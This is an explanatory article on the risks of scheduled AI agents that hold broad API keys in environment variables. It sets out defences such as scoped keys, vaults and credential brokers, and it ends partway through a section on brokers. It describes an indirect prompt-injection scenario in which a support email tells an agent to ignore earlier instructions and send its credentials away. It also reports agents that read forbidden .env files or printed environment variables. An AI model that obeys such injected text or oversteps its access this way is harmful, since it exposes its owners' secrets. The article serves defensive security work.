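# Scheduled AI agents that hold broad API keys in environment variables

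## What the setup is and why it is common

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a command shell or web requests. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as "hybrid software systems" that join ordinary code to AI models. An agent's next step can depend on whatever text it has just read, whereas a programmer fixes most of a conventional program's steps in advance.

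A scheduled agent starts on a timer and runs with no person present. To do anything useful, it has to reach other services, which require credentials. The usual credential is an API key, a secret string that a service accepts as proof of the right to use its programming interface. The quickest way to give an agent its keys is through environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

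Many people build scheduled agents that get their API keys from environment variables. The keys are often broad and rarely expire, and the agent can read them, so little limits the damage if someone tricks the agent, or if it makes a mistake or leaks a key. Engineers disagree about how much this matters. Some think the setup is good enough for many jobs. Others would keep the keys out of the agent's reach, issue keys that have fewer permissions and expire sooner, or restrict what the agent can do regardless of which keys it holds.

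### The 02:00 job

A small software company might have one Linux server, where a timer starts an agent at 02:00 every night. The agent reads the new support emails, files an issue on GitHub (where the company keeps its code) for each bug a customer describes, and posts a summary to Slack. The helpdesk software stores incoming mail in the production database, which customers' accounts also depend on, so the agent fetches the messages from there.

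One engineer built it in an afternoon. Next to the agent's code sits a text file called `.env`:

```
MODEL_API_KEY=...
GITHUB_TOKEN=...
SLACK_TOKEN=...
DATABASE_URL=postgres://triage:PASSWORD@db.internal/production
```

The engineer created each credential with whatever permissions made the first test run succeed, and never went back to trim them.

| Credential | What the job needs | What the credential permits |
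| --- | --- | --- |
| Model key | A few dozen calls to one model | Any call, billed to the company, up to its spending cap |
| GitHub token | Opening issues in one repository | Writing to every repository |
| Slack token | Posting in one channel | Posting in any public channel |
| Database password | Reading one table of emails | Reading and changing every table |

The job is ordinary. *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a hosted service for scheduled agents, gives as its first example a job that runs every night at 2am, takes the top bug from an issue tracker and attempts a fix. In the service's documentation, Anthropic also suggests a weeknight job that labels new issues, assigns owners and posts a summary to Slack.

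### From the file to the model

Before 02:00, the GitHub token is a line of plain text on a disk, and the file's permissions determine who can read it. People sometimes set those permissions too loosely. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that Claude Desktop's configuration file, where users put keys for their agent's tools, was readable by any user or process on the Mac its researchers examined. An attacker would need only a way to read that file to get the keys.

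The timer here is cron, the standard Unix scheduler. Cron starts jobs in a minimal environment and skips the user's shell profile, so a key that worked when the engineer tested by hand is missing at night unless she supplies it explicitly. *Local Scripts and Schedulers*, a 2026 how-to guide for this sort of job, first shows the key typed straight into the cron entry, then recommends a short start script that loads it from a file only its owner can read. Our engineer did the latter:

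```
set -a
. /opt/triage/.env
set +a
exec /usr/bin/python3 /opt/triage/agent.py
```

The first line makes the shell export every variable defined after it. The second reads the four secrets. The last replaces the shell with the agent program, and the kernel passes the variables to it. On Linux the environment is an array of `name=value` strings, which a new program receives through the system call that starts it, according to Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*. The agent process therefore has all four secrets in memory before the model produces any output.

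When one process creates another, the child inherits a copy of the parent's environment, including any credentials stored there. Suppose the model outputs the shell command `git log`. The agent program starts a shell, the shell starts `git`, and both receive the GitHub token, the Slack token, the model key and the database password. If the model runs a command to install a software package, the package's installation script also receives all four, though it needs none of them.

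A child process inherits its parent's environment variables unless the programmer deliberately removes them. Lennart Poettering, who wrote systemd (the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions), sees this default as the problem. "Almost nothing in this world sanitizes env vars," he wrote in a mailing-list exchange, *Environment-variable security?* (2018). The systemd manual describes environment variables as "not suitable for passing secrets", partly because of inheritance and partly because systemd exposes the variables it sets for a service to unprivileged programs on the same machine, through the message bus Linux programs use to communicate. The exposure through the message bus would not affect our engineer's cron job, since her start script sets the variables itself, but it would if she moved the keys into a systemd service file.

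Other processes can also read the agent's keys. Linux presents each process's starting environment as a file, `/proc/PID/environ`, where PID is the process's number. The kernel's permission check normally lets programs running under the same user account read this file. Deleting the variables after the agent has read its keys does not help much, because the file does not reflect changes that a process makes to its environment after it starts, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*.

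So far the model has received none of this. It runs on the provider's computers and receives only text, which engineers call its context: the instructions, the emails and the results of earlier tool calls. A key enters the context when a tool's output contains it. For example, if a database connection fails, the model might reasonably check the settings by asking to run `env`, which prints every environment variable. The agent program runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the provider for the next step. The key is then on another company's servers and in any transcript the agent program keeps, and the model can copy it into anything it writes next, including a GitHub issue or a Slack summary.

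Keys collect in transcripts, which are easy to overlook. Trail of Bits found that Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in agents, kept conversation logs that every user of the machine could read, including any keys that had passed through the chat. An ordinary error log can also contain a key if the program prints it while reporting a failure.

A model can also use a key or send it elsewhere without seeing it. If it writes a command that contains `$GITHUB_TOKEN`, the shell substitutes the real value before running the command. One line can post the whole environment to an outside web address, and the model's context will contain only the command and the server's reply. Filters that scan the model's text for strings that look like keys would miss this.

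The agent attaches its token to each request. GitHub looks the token up in its records and, if it is valid, does what the record allows. A leaked token is useful to others because this check does not establish who sent the request. Some services can also restrict a key to certain network addresses, but the engineer has to switch that on. Otherwise a copy works from any machine, and GitHub's log attributes the copy's actions to the token's owner. Engineers call this kind of credential a bearer token. The hosted service also has one, which starts a job on demand. Anthropic planned for the theft of that token by labelling any text sent with it as untrusted data for the agent, because anyone who holds the token can send text.

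### Four separate weaknesses

The 02:00 job has four properties that make it unsafe.

A credential's scope is the set of operations and data it permits. Every credential in the table above has a far broader scope than the job requires. The database password is the worst, because the agent needs only to read one database table but can empty all of them.

The agent's keys are also long-lived, which means they stay valid for months or until someone revokes them. The engineer set no expiry date on the GitHub token, so a copy in a backup or log from last winter still works. @IT, a Japanese trade publication, pointed out in September 2026 that companies review a person's account when that person joins, changes jobs or leaves, but have no such occasion to review an agent's keys. The keys accumulate and stay valid after everyone has forgotten what they were for.

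The agent can also read the keys. This is a greater risk because its job is to read email from strangers, so people other than the engineer can influence what it does. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. Kim and colleagues call it indirect when the attacker has no access to the agent and plants the text in a page or document that the agent will later fetch. A support inbox is vulnerable because its address is public and the agent opens every message. In the scenario that @IT describes, an ordinary customer inquiry leads the agent to text telling it to ignore the earlier conversation and send the credentials in its environment variables to a given address. The model follows the instruction and sends the three keys to that address, although nothing has malfunctioned.

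Testing would show whether a particular model follows an instruction that blunt. The setup only puts the instruction and the keys in the same process.

Finally, a scheduled agent often runs when nobody is there to approve its actions. When a developer uses an agent at her desk, it can ask her before it runs a risky command. At 02:00 it has nobody to ask, so a builder who wants the job finished by morning lets it proceed without approval. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its hosted service that there were "no approval prompts during a run", though it has since added circumstances in which a run stops to wait for its owner. A home-made cron job has only the approval checks that the engineer wrote, and usually there are none.

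An engineer can change the token's scope, its lifetime, whether the agent holds it, or whether a person approves the agent's requests, without changing the other three. If a GitHub token can only open issues in one repository but lasts for years, a thief can fill the tracker with junk for that long but can't touch the code. If the token has full write access but expires after fifteen minutes, a copy found in last week's log is useless, but an injected instruction could still make the agent rewrite every repository during a scheduled run. Another program could attach the token to the agent's requests so that the agent never holds it. Nobody could then steal the token from the agent, but the agent could still send a harmful request and have the token attached. A person who reads each request before approving it might catch the harmful one.

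Some of the remedies are forms of containment, which means limits on an agent's effects that hold even when the agent misbehaves. For example, if the agent's database account lacks write permission, the database refuses any write command, even if an email has persuaded the agent to send it. A line in the prompt saying "never modify the production tables" is not containment, because it works only as long as the model follows it.

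Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which more flexibility makes an agent more useful but also gives an attacker more to work with. They grade agents on several dimensions of flexibility, including how far the agent relies on outside data, how much sensitive data it can reach, and whether it can change things or only look them up. The 02:00 job is near the flexible end of all three because it takes text from anyone, reaches customer records and can execute commands. Its actual task, sorting email into bug reports, would not require most of that flexibility.

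### The limits that remain

The setup does have some limits, though the engineer did not choose them with attacks in mind.

The operating system still limits the agent to what its account is allowed to do. If cron starts the agent under a separate account, the kernel stops it from reading other users' private files or altering the system. But if an engineer adds the job to her own crontab, the agent runs under her account and can access her files and the keys she uses to log in to other machines. Scheduled tasks in Anthropic's desktop application run this way, on the user's computer, and Anthropic describes them as having "direct access to your files and tools".

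Each credential also gives only limited access. The GitHub token is broad, but it does not open the payroll system. In our example, the production database accepts connections only from inside the company's network, so someone outside it who steals the password cannot log in directly. This restriction does not stop the agent, which already runs inside the network.

Providers limit how often scheduled agents run and how much they can spend. A spending cap on the model key limits the bill, and *Local Scripts and Schedulers* advises setting a usage alert before turning the timer on, since a scheduled job can spend money without anyone noticing. Anthropic's hosted service rejects schedules more frequent than once an hour. When the service launched, its cheapest listed plan included five runs a day and the Team and Enterprise plans included twenty-five, with more available for extra payment. These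 caps protect well against a job that loops all night but do little against a single bad action, because one database command can delete a table and one request can publish a password.

Hosted and home-made versions differ most in network access. By default, runs on Anthropic's servers can contact only services the user has connected separately and an approved list of destinations, such as package registries, cloud providers and common development sites. An ordinary Linux server has no such list, so the 02:00 agent can send data to any address on the internet unless someone has added a rule restricting it.

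### How common it is

The pattern spread partly because the tools use it by default. OpenAI's Python library automatically checks for an environment variable called `OPENAI_API_KEY`, so the shortest working program reads its key from there. Storing keys in environment variables also used to be considered the careful alternative to writing them into source code.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other services that Anthropic released in November 2024, uses the same convention. An MCP server is a small program that sits between an agent and a service. It offers the agent a list of tools, such as "create issue" or "run query", and makes the actual requests, so it needs the service's credentials. It often runs on the same machine as the agent, which starts it as a child process and exchanges text with it directly. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification,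 servers run this way should not use the protocol's own sign-in procedure and should instead "retrieve credentials from the environment". WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes this rule as still in force in the July 2026 revision, which was current in September.

If our engineer replaced her GitHub code with a local MCP server, she would be following the standard by passing it the token in an environment variable. Elsewhere, the protocol uses a sign-in procedure based on OAuth, in which a user approves an application and the application receives a token, ideally one that has limited scope and expires soon. Trail of Bits recommends OAuth wherever a service supports it, but many services don't, so the maker of an MCP server for one of them has little choice but to ask for a key.

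At least one company, Anthropic, has begun to change its official advice on where to store keys. In April 2026, it told users of its hosted scheduled tasks to put "API keys, tokens, or other secrets" into environment variables. It now warns that anyone who uses the environment can see those variables, and directs users to a separate setting for keys.

The most cited figures on how common this is come from Astrix, which sells tools for managing the credentials of software and agents. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 53% of open-source MCP servers rely on static credentials (API keys or personal access tokens) and that 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables. Only 8.5% of servers use OAuth.

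Astrix found the servers by searching GitHub, whose search interface returns at most 1,000 results per query. To get around that limit, the researchers ran many narrow queries, by programming language and by telltale lines of code, with the most-starred projects first, and collected 5,205 repositories. They downloaded each one's README, the page of instructions for users, and had a language model classify whether the project was a real MCP server, what credentials it required, and how users were to supply them. About 30% were not real servers, which leaves about 3,600 rather than the "5,200 servers" in the study's title.

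Skverer acknowledges weaknesses in the classification. The model put 26.4% of servers in an "unknown" category although their instructions mentioned credentials, three times as many as it assigned to OAuth. The main finding would hold even if every unknown server used OAuth, since static credentials would still lead by 53% to about 35%. The 79% figure is less certain for two reasons. It covers only API keys, not personal access tokens such as the one our engineer uses for GitHub, and the model had trouble telling configuration files from environment variables, because values in the files are often loaded into the variables. An attempt to sort tools into harmless and sensitive ones failed altogether.

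The sample leans towards popular projects, and a README records what a developer recommends, which may differ from what users do. A README also cannot show how broad a user's key is or when it expires. Astrix has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Its free tool fetches the secret from a secure vault when the server starts, then places it in the server's environment variables. This removes the file from the disk but leaves the later steps unchanged, and Skverer concedes that it does nothing about keys that are too broad or last too long.

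The Astrix count is about a year old, and the field changes quickly. A chart in Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* shows one public directory growing from 714 MCP servers in January 2025 to 16,098 that July. There seems to be no newer count of how servers take their credentials. In September 2026, @IT relied on the Astrix figures when it called the `.env` method the majority practice.

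The Astrix study covered connectors but did not measure scheduled jobs. The same connector can serve a developer who watches every step or a scheduled job that runs unattended at 02:00. There appears to be no published figure for how often broad keys, environment variables and unattended runs are combined, so the evidence is indirect. How-to guides teach this setup. When Anthropic launched its hosted service in April 2026, it said that developers who automated their work with its coding agent had until then been managing the cron jobs and MCP servers themselves.

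## The case for keeping keys in environment variables

Developers started putting keys in environment variables because many had been typing keys straight into source code. Anyone who could read the code could then use the key, and deleting the line didn't help, because version-control software such as Git keeps every earlier version. People still make this mistake. In *A practical guide to securing secrets in data science projects* (2025), a practitioner admits to having committed API keys by accident, and now starts with environment variables.

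The best-known version of the advice comes from the Twelve-Factor App, a set of rules for web applications written by engineers at the hosting company Heroku. Its *III. Config* tells developers to keep in the environment whatever varies between installations of a program, such as credentials and the database's address, so that the code can be identical everywhere. An early draft by Adam Wiggins, *III. Config* (2011), already included a test for this separation, which a team passes if it could publish its code without giving away any credentials.

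The published rule recommends environment variables for practical reasons. An operator can change one without touching the code, developers are unlikely to commit one to the repository by accident, and they work the same way in every programming language and operating system. The rule describes configuration files kept out of the repository as a "huge improvement" on keys in code, but notes that people commit such files by mistake and leave them scattered around in different formats.

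Our engineer's keys are in environment variables only while the job runs. For the rest of the day they are in her `.env` file, which is the kind of file the rule was meant to avoid.

### The program that reads the key

None of the Twelve-Factor reasons addresses what a program does with a key after reading it. That omission was reasonable for a web application in 2011. The application passed its database password to a database library on every request because a programmer had written code to do so. A bug could still leak the password, but text from a visitor would not normally cause the program to search for it.

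An agent with a shell can search for keys. In *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), a blogger at eve.gd describes a colleague whose instruction file told his coding agent not to read `.env`. The agent read the file anyway and sent the contents to the model provider's servers. This is one second-hand anecdote, so it doesn't show how often such leaks happen. But the post mentions no attacker, so the agent apparently leaked the contents just by trying to do its work.

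The old assumption can still hold for some agents. The program around the model is ordinary code. If the model's only tools are two fixed functions, one that fetches emails and one that opens an issue, those functions read the keys and the model has no way to print them. Anthropic's GitHub Action, which runs its coding agent inside GitHub's automation service, starts out close to this. According to Anthropic's *GitHub Actions*, an agent given a plain-text prompt has no shell and no access to GitHub's interface until the owner grants specific tools. Our engineer gave her agent a shell, so following the Twelve-Factor advice is little evidence that her keys are safe.

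### Running without a person

Defenders of environment variables mostly argue from convenience, which matters a lot for a scheduled job because it has to get its key at 02:00 with nobody present. *It's been a while since the Twelve-Factor App was created* calls the approach "still a great solution" for most teams, because most hosting platforms let an operator replace a key by changing one value and restarting the program. A nightly job doesn't even need a separate restart, since it starts afresh every night and picks up the new key then. Someone still has to remember to replace the key, which our engineer has never done.

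Nearly every tool also accepts a key this way, and switching to another method can be awkward. In a 2023 mailing-list thread, *How to get Credential into Environment variable?*, a user who had encrypted a secret with systemd's newer credentials mechanism asked how to get it back into an environment variable. Someone replied that the mechanism existed to replace environment variables, which were "an awful way to pass credentials". That may be right, but a tool that reads its key only from an environment variable still needs the key there.

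The alternatives have their own problems when an agent runs unattended. *Securing API keys on your workstation*, by security specialist Lenny Zeltser, compares five places to keep a key. The table below condenses his ratings.

| Where the key is kept | Can malware under your account read it without asking? | What one compromise exposes | Use in unattended jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain-text file, such as `.env` | Yes | The keys in that file | Works everywhere |
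| Operating system's keychain | Yes, while unlocked | Everything in the keychain | Good, if it unlocks automatically |
| Password vault | No, a person approves each use | The whole account | Poor |
| Vault limited to certain keys | No | That one vault | Poor |
| Service account (a vault login for programs) | The login token sits on the machine | The vaults it can open | Good |

The two options that keep malware out require a person to respond, so an agent running unattended at 02:00 can't use them. Zeltser defaults to the keychain for everyday and automated keys, partly because password-stealing malware often concentrates on plain-text files. But the keychain usually unlocks when somebody logs in, which suits a laptop better than a server that nobody logs in to for weeks. On such a server, the engineer would have to arrange the unlocking herself.

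The remaining options are the file and the service account. Someone who steals the file gets only the keys in it, whereas a tool with access to an ordinary 1Password account can read everything in the account, including items unrelated to the job.

Zeltser treats storing a key and delivering it to the agent as separate choices, which defenders and critics of environment variables often treat as one. A start script can fetch a key from a vault and put it in the environment. This removes the plain-text file, so a stolen backup no longer contains the key, but the agent still gets the same key through the environment.

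### The first credential

A vault has to authenticate each requester before releasing a key. A person can type a password or use a fingerprint reader, but a scheduled job needs its own credential, which the engineer has to store where the job can read it, quite possibly in the `.env` file that the vault was supposed to replace. Defenders of environment variables conclude that the vault has moved the secret and added another service that can fail overnight.

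This is a good objection to the claim that a vault solves the problem. As the last row of the table shows, whoever steals a service account's token gets everything the token can open. If the engineer gives the account access to a vault containing her four keys, a thief who copies the token gets about as much as one who copies the `.env` file, but the thief gets much more if she gives it access to the company's main vault.

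Moving the secret does have some value, though. She can revoke one token instead of searching for copies of four keys, provided nobody has used the token yet. If someone has, the four keys are exposed and she has to replace them too. A vault that logs its reads would help her find out whether the token has been used.

Some systems can also avoid storing the first credential as a copyable string. On a machine with a TPM (a security chip), systemd can encrypt a credential with a key derived from the chip, so that the file on disk is useless on any other computer. On some platforms, a job can prove its identity with a statement signed by the platform (workload identity), and Anthropic's GitHub Action supports this for reaching Anthropic's models. A small company with one Linux server may have no platform to sign such a statement, but the server may well have a TPM. Encrypting the keys with it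 would protect them in the engineer's backups but not from her agent, because systemd decrypts them when the job starts.

### Coarse keys

Some services offer only keys that can do everything their owner can do. A defender can fairly say that advice to use a narrower key is no help with these services, and that the broad key might as well go in an environment variable.

There seems to be no published count of how many services are like this, but some examples show the limits users run into. GitHub requires an owner who installs Anthropic's GitHub app to accept all of its permissions, including some that only other Anthropic features use. Anthropic suggests that organizations wanting fewer permissions create their own app, but that takes work. Price can also be an obstacle. Zeltser's clean way to restrict a program to one 1Password vault needs a service account, which 1Password sells only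 to business customers. For personal plans, he suggests a workaround with a guest account.

A static key doesn't have to be broad, however. According to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, each of the company's hosted scheduled jobs (called routines) has a token that can only start that routine. The coarse-key argument also applies to little of the 02:00 job. PostgreSQL, the database in our example, can limit an account to reading one table, and GitHub can limit a token to one repository, but the engineer never narrowed her keys.

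Where a service offers only one powerful key, the operator could open a separate account for the job and put nothing valuable in it. The key would still control the whole account, but the account would be small. This works for a mailing service but not for a production database, whose value lies in the data already there.

### Low stakes

The most persuasive argument for environment variables is that the alternatives can take more work than the risk justifies. Suppose a hobbyist's agent reads a few news sites every morning and writes a summary to a file. Its only key is a model key with a hard spending cap of $20 a month. If a thief used up the cap every month for a year before the owner noticed, the loss would be $240. Setting up a vault or a credential broker (a trusted process that adds the key to requests so that the agent never holds it) might take a day, plus upkeep whenever it breaks,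 and many people would reasonably skip it.

The loss in this calculation should be the worst that all the keys in the process permit, plus whatever the agent can reach through the account it runs under. People get the calculation wrong when they judge the stakes by what the job does. The 02:00 job sorts bug reports, and a bad summary does the company almost no harm, but the agent could use its database password to destroy the production database. The hobbyist's agent might hold only the $20 key, but if it runs under her own account and has a shell, it can also read her documents.

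The possible harm also tends to grow after the decision is made. The hobbyist may later want the summary by email and add a key to her mail account to the same file. The next morning, the agent that reads news sites can also read her email and request password resets for her other accounts, though nothing in the setup has made her weigh the risks and benefits again.

### What vendors recommend now

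Vendors still deliver keys to unattended agents through environment variables, and some recommend it. The announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes scheduled runs and a vault where customers store keys. Agents then "access secrets like API keys as environment variables", so they can log in to command-line tools without anyone writing keys into prompts or code.

Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, has a web version that can run on a schedule. Kiro encrypts secrets in storage and exposes them to the agent as environment variables inside an isolated sandbox. Its documentation, updated in August 2026, warns that the agent "may exfiltrate these secrets through code changes, logs, or external requests". It tells users to provide only the secrets the task needs and to use the agent only with repositories they trust. Our engineer's job would meet neither condition because it has broad keys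 and a public inbox.

Other vendors separate keys from ordinary settings. Augment Code, which also makes a coding agent, says variables attached to a shared environment are for "non-sensitive defaults only", since everyone using the environment shares them. Keys go in a secrets manager that does not display values once they are saved. This stops colleagues from reading a key there, but a session that uses the key can still read it.

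Anthropic's advice, which has since changed, used to contradict itself. In July 2026, Anthropic still told people creating a routine to supply API keys as environment variables. Its *Configure cloud environments*, which covers the environments that routines run in, advised against this but offered no dedicated place for secrets. If a session needed a key anyway, users were advised to add it and accept that others using the environment could read it. A user who followed the warning could therefore have had no way to run the job, which is roughly what defenders of environment variables complain about.

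These recommendations show that the method works and that vendors expect people to need it. They are weaker evidence that it is safe, because vendors also want their products to work with existing tools right away.

### Objections older than agents

MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has listed leaks through environment variables as a weakness since 2006, before the Twelve-Factor App existed. Its *CWE-526* entry now warns that child processes can inherit the variables and that a program can copy their contents into messages, headers or log files. Its examples include a content-management system that displayed environment variables in debug mode and a build tool that logged password variables. A crash report that includes the process's environment would leak keys the same way.

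MITRE recommends encrypting the value. Where that isn't practical, it prefers a properly protected configuration file to an environment variable, the opposite of the Twelve-Factor preference. Wiggins wanted to stop developers from publishing a key along with their code, while MITRE is concerned about a running program exposing one. A file outside the project's folder, readable only by the job's account, would do much to prevent both.

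The older weakness has already appeared in agent software. cve.yack.one's *CWE-526*, a mirror of public vulnerability records, lists an October 2026 flaw in Letta, a framework for building agents. Letta's local sandbox ran tools as child processes that inherited all of the server's environment variables, so a user who could run a tool could read the server's secrets.

systemd's replacement for environment variables deals with inheritance directly. It gives a service its credentials as files when the service starts and removes them when it stops. It restricts the files to the service's user account, and the kernel checks every attempt to open one. It also keeps them in memory that the system never writes to disk. If the engineer moved her job to systemd and used this feature, printing the environment would no longer reveal her keys, and neither would an error log that recorded it.

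But her agent's shell runs under the same account as the agent, so it passes the kernel's check. The environment variable `CREDENTIALS_DIRECTORY` contains the path to the files, so a model could read the GitHub token with one `cat` command, either unprompted or because of instructions in an email. The change is still worth making, since accidental leaks are probably more common than clever ones. But it only fixes the problem from 2006, and agents have introduced a new one because they can fetch the keys themselves.

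### The Vercel breach

Hosted schedulers add another party that holds the keys. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, stores customers' environment variables and supplies them to the customers' programs. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had read some of these variables.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker first compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker then took over the employee's Google work account, then their Vercel account, and reached internal systems that could list and decrypt customers' variables not marked "sensitive", a setting that stops people from reading a value back later. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a few more compromised accounts. It did not close the incident until October.

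Encryption did not prevent this. According to SANS, a security training organization, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company stores all customer environment variables "fully encrypted at rest". Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals a disk, but this attacker had got into Vercel's systems, which could decrypt the ordinary variables.

Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project, or a whole account, would not make them safe. The stolen keys belonged to other services, which would accept them until the customer replaced them. A customer whose variables held twenty long-lived keys had to replace each one at the service that issued it. Similarly, deleting a key stored in GitHub for Anthropic's GitHub Action leaves the key itself valid.

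The breach is much better evidence against leaving broad, long-lived keys with a host and relying on the word "encrypted" than against environment variables themselves. The attacker would have done as well against any store whose contents the platform could decrypt and display, whatever the vendor called it, but could not have reached a `.env` file on the engineer's own server. The customers did nothing wrong that night, and no agent misbehaved. The customers' potential losses depended on what each key could do and how quickly they could replace it.

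### When the view holds

Environment variables are suitable for keys that would do little harm if stolen, such as a model key with a hard spending cap or a key that can only read public data. A token that posts to one internal channel is probably suitable too, if colleagues know not to trust everything that appears there. A key that can change production data or read a mailbox is not, however carefully the owner protects the file that stores it. Each job should have its own keys, so that the owner can revoke them without breaking anything else, and its process should contain only those keys.

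The risk also depends on what the agent reads, which people easily misjudge. A company's own sales figures are fairly safe, but strangers can send invitations to a private calendar, and an error log can contain whatever a visitor typed into a form. If outsiders can write text that the agent reads, and the agent has a shell and open network access, the owner should assume that those outsiders may eventually get the keys. That risk can still be acceptable when the keys are worth very little, as with the hobbyist who reads news sites, provided the agent runs under an account with nothing else in it.

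The owner should also be able to limit the loss, tolerate it, and reverse it afterwards. The hobbyist can do this with a $20 cap, but our engineer can't while her agent holds the production database password.

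## The case for keeping the key away from the agent

Our engineer could stop her agent from leaking its keys by keeping them out of the agent's process, without changing their permissions or expiry dates. An agent that never holds a key cannot disclose it, whatever the agent reads and however badly the model behaves. Neither a prompt instruction nor a filter on the agent's output can guarantee that.

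Disclosures are also hard to undo. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key pasted into an agent's conversation can be copied into the chat history, execution logs, the agent's stored memories, error messages and any code the agent writes. Many of these systems are designed to store text and retrieve it later, so the owner can't count on deleting every copy and has to replace the key.

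### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also disclose keys when nobody is attacking them. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case the network security company NordLayer found with its monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file, which also contained production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an outside AI service.

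When the assistant later worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it instead printed all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then admitted the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

This is a single case from a company that sells a product for catching such leaks, so it doesn't show how common they are. But the assistant needed the GitLab token and had been told where to find it, so a rule against opening the file would have stopped the work. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says the mistake was repeated because agents don't retain rules between sessions. A scheduled agent that starts afresh every night could make the same mistake on each run.

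The second case involves many more people. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before running most shell commands. When a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file in the project's folder. The rule sometimes contains the exact command, including any password or key. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives the example of a command that uses an access token to fetch a project's issues. After the user approves the command this way, the settings file contains the token in plain text.

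Apiiro, an application security company, searched public GitHub repositories for these files in early November 2026. It found 104,185 copies, and 1,122 of them held 1,379 distinct secrets, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. The count rises to 2,539 when older versions of the file, settings files that teams share deliberately, and saved agent transcripts are included. Two popular scanning programs both missed 215 of the 1,122 files. As Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains, scanners look for the formats that key issuers use, and a password in the middle of a command can look like an ordinary word.

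Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the program tells Git to ignore the file when it creates it, so people must have created the exposed copies by hand and committed them. But that exclusion is not copied with the project, so it works only on the machine where Claude Code set it up. Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories. GitGuardian, another security company, reviewed about 3,000 leaks and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves a la* (2026).

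Only about 1% of the files Apiiro found contained a secret, and Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked. GitGuardian, which did check whether secrets worked, found 31,088 distinct credentials in copies of the file that people had uploaded since January 2025. Of these, 5,343 (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, for reasons GitGuardian could not explain.

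These leaks came from developers approving commands at their desks, not from scheduled agents. Each developer could have noticed the key in the command, but thousands apparently didn't. If the agent had been given only a stand-in for the key, the settings file would have contained the stand-in, and publishing the file would have done little harm.

### How a credential broker works

Suppose our engineer gives her GitHub token to a credential broker, the trusted process that adds keys to requests on the agent's behalf. In the agent's `GITHUB_TOKEN` variable she puts a placeholder, which is a string that GitHub would reject. At 02:00 the agent decides to open an issue. Its GitHub client reads the variable as usual and builds this request:

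```
POST /repos/acme/app/issues
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-4c19
```

The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose network traffic has to pass through the broker's proxy. The proxy checks whether the placeholder's key may go to `api.github.com`. If so, it replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated request, creates the issue and replies, and the proxy passes the reply back to the agent. If the agent sends the same request to a server not approved for that key, the proxy either blocks it or forwards it with the placeholder unchanged, so the server doesn't receive the real token.

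GitHub's interface uses HTTPS, which encrypts each request so that machines along the way can't read or alter it. The proxy therefore has to decrypt the agent's request, make the substitution, and encrypt it again for GitHub. This works only if the software in the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate, which the sandbox's builder normally sets up.

The agent must also have no access to the broker's storage. If our engineer ran the broker on her server under the same account as the agent, with no sandbox between them, the agent could use its shell to open the broker's configuration file and read the token.

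Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service with scheduled runs and vaults for keys, has offered a broker of this kind for environment variables since June 2026. The customer registers a key, the variable's name and the domains allowed to receive the key. The agent reads the variable as it would from a `.env` file but gets only a placeholder. Anthropic attaches the real key to requests for the permitted domains at the edge of the sandbox's network.

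Command-line tools that look for their key in an environment variable can work without modification, as long as they send the key in a web request. The customer can also replace a key in the vault while an agent is running, and the agent's next request will use the new one.

The vault has separate credential types for MCP servers. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes one for a fixed token and one for OAuth, where Anthropic requests new access tokens as the old ones expire. In April 2026, the security blogger hi120ki reviewed the service in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* and concluded that code in the sandbox could not reach the credentials. Anthropic later added environment variables to vaults, which brought new settings that a customer can get wrong.

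Docker Sandboxes does much the same on the user's own computer. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, and the agent sees a placeholder such as `proxy-managed` instead of its key. For requests to services Docker supports by default, including GitHub and the main model providers, the proxy overwrites the authentication header with the real key, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. For other services, the user can register a custom secret. Docker then generates a random placeholder and replaces it with the real secret when it appears in the right header of a request to the right host.

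### Where the broker sends the key

A placeholder protects the key only if the broker restricts where it substitutes the real key. Anthropic's technical reference *Credentials* describes two settings. With `limited`, the broker substitutes the key only on requests to hosts the customer has listed, up to a maximum of 16. With `unrestricted`, it substitutes the key on requests to any host that the sandbox's configuration lets the agent contact, so the sandbox's network policy becomes "the only boundary on where the secret can reach".

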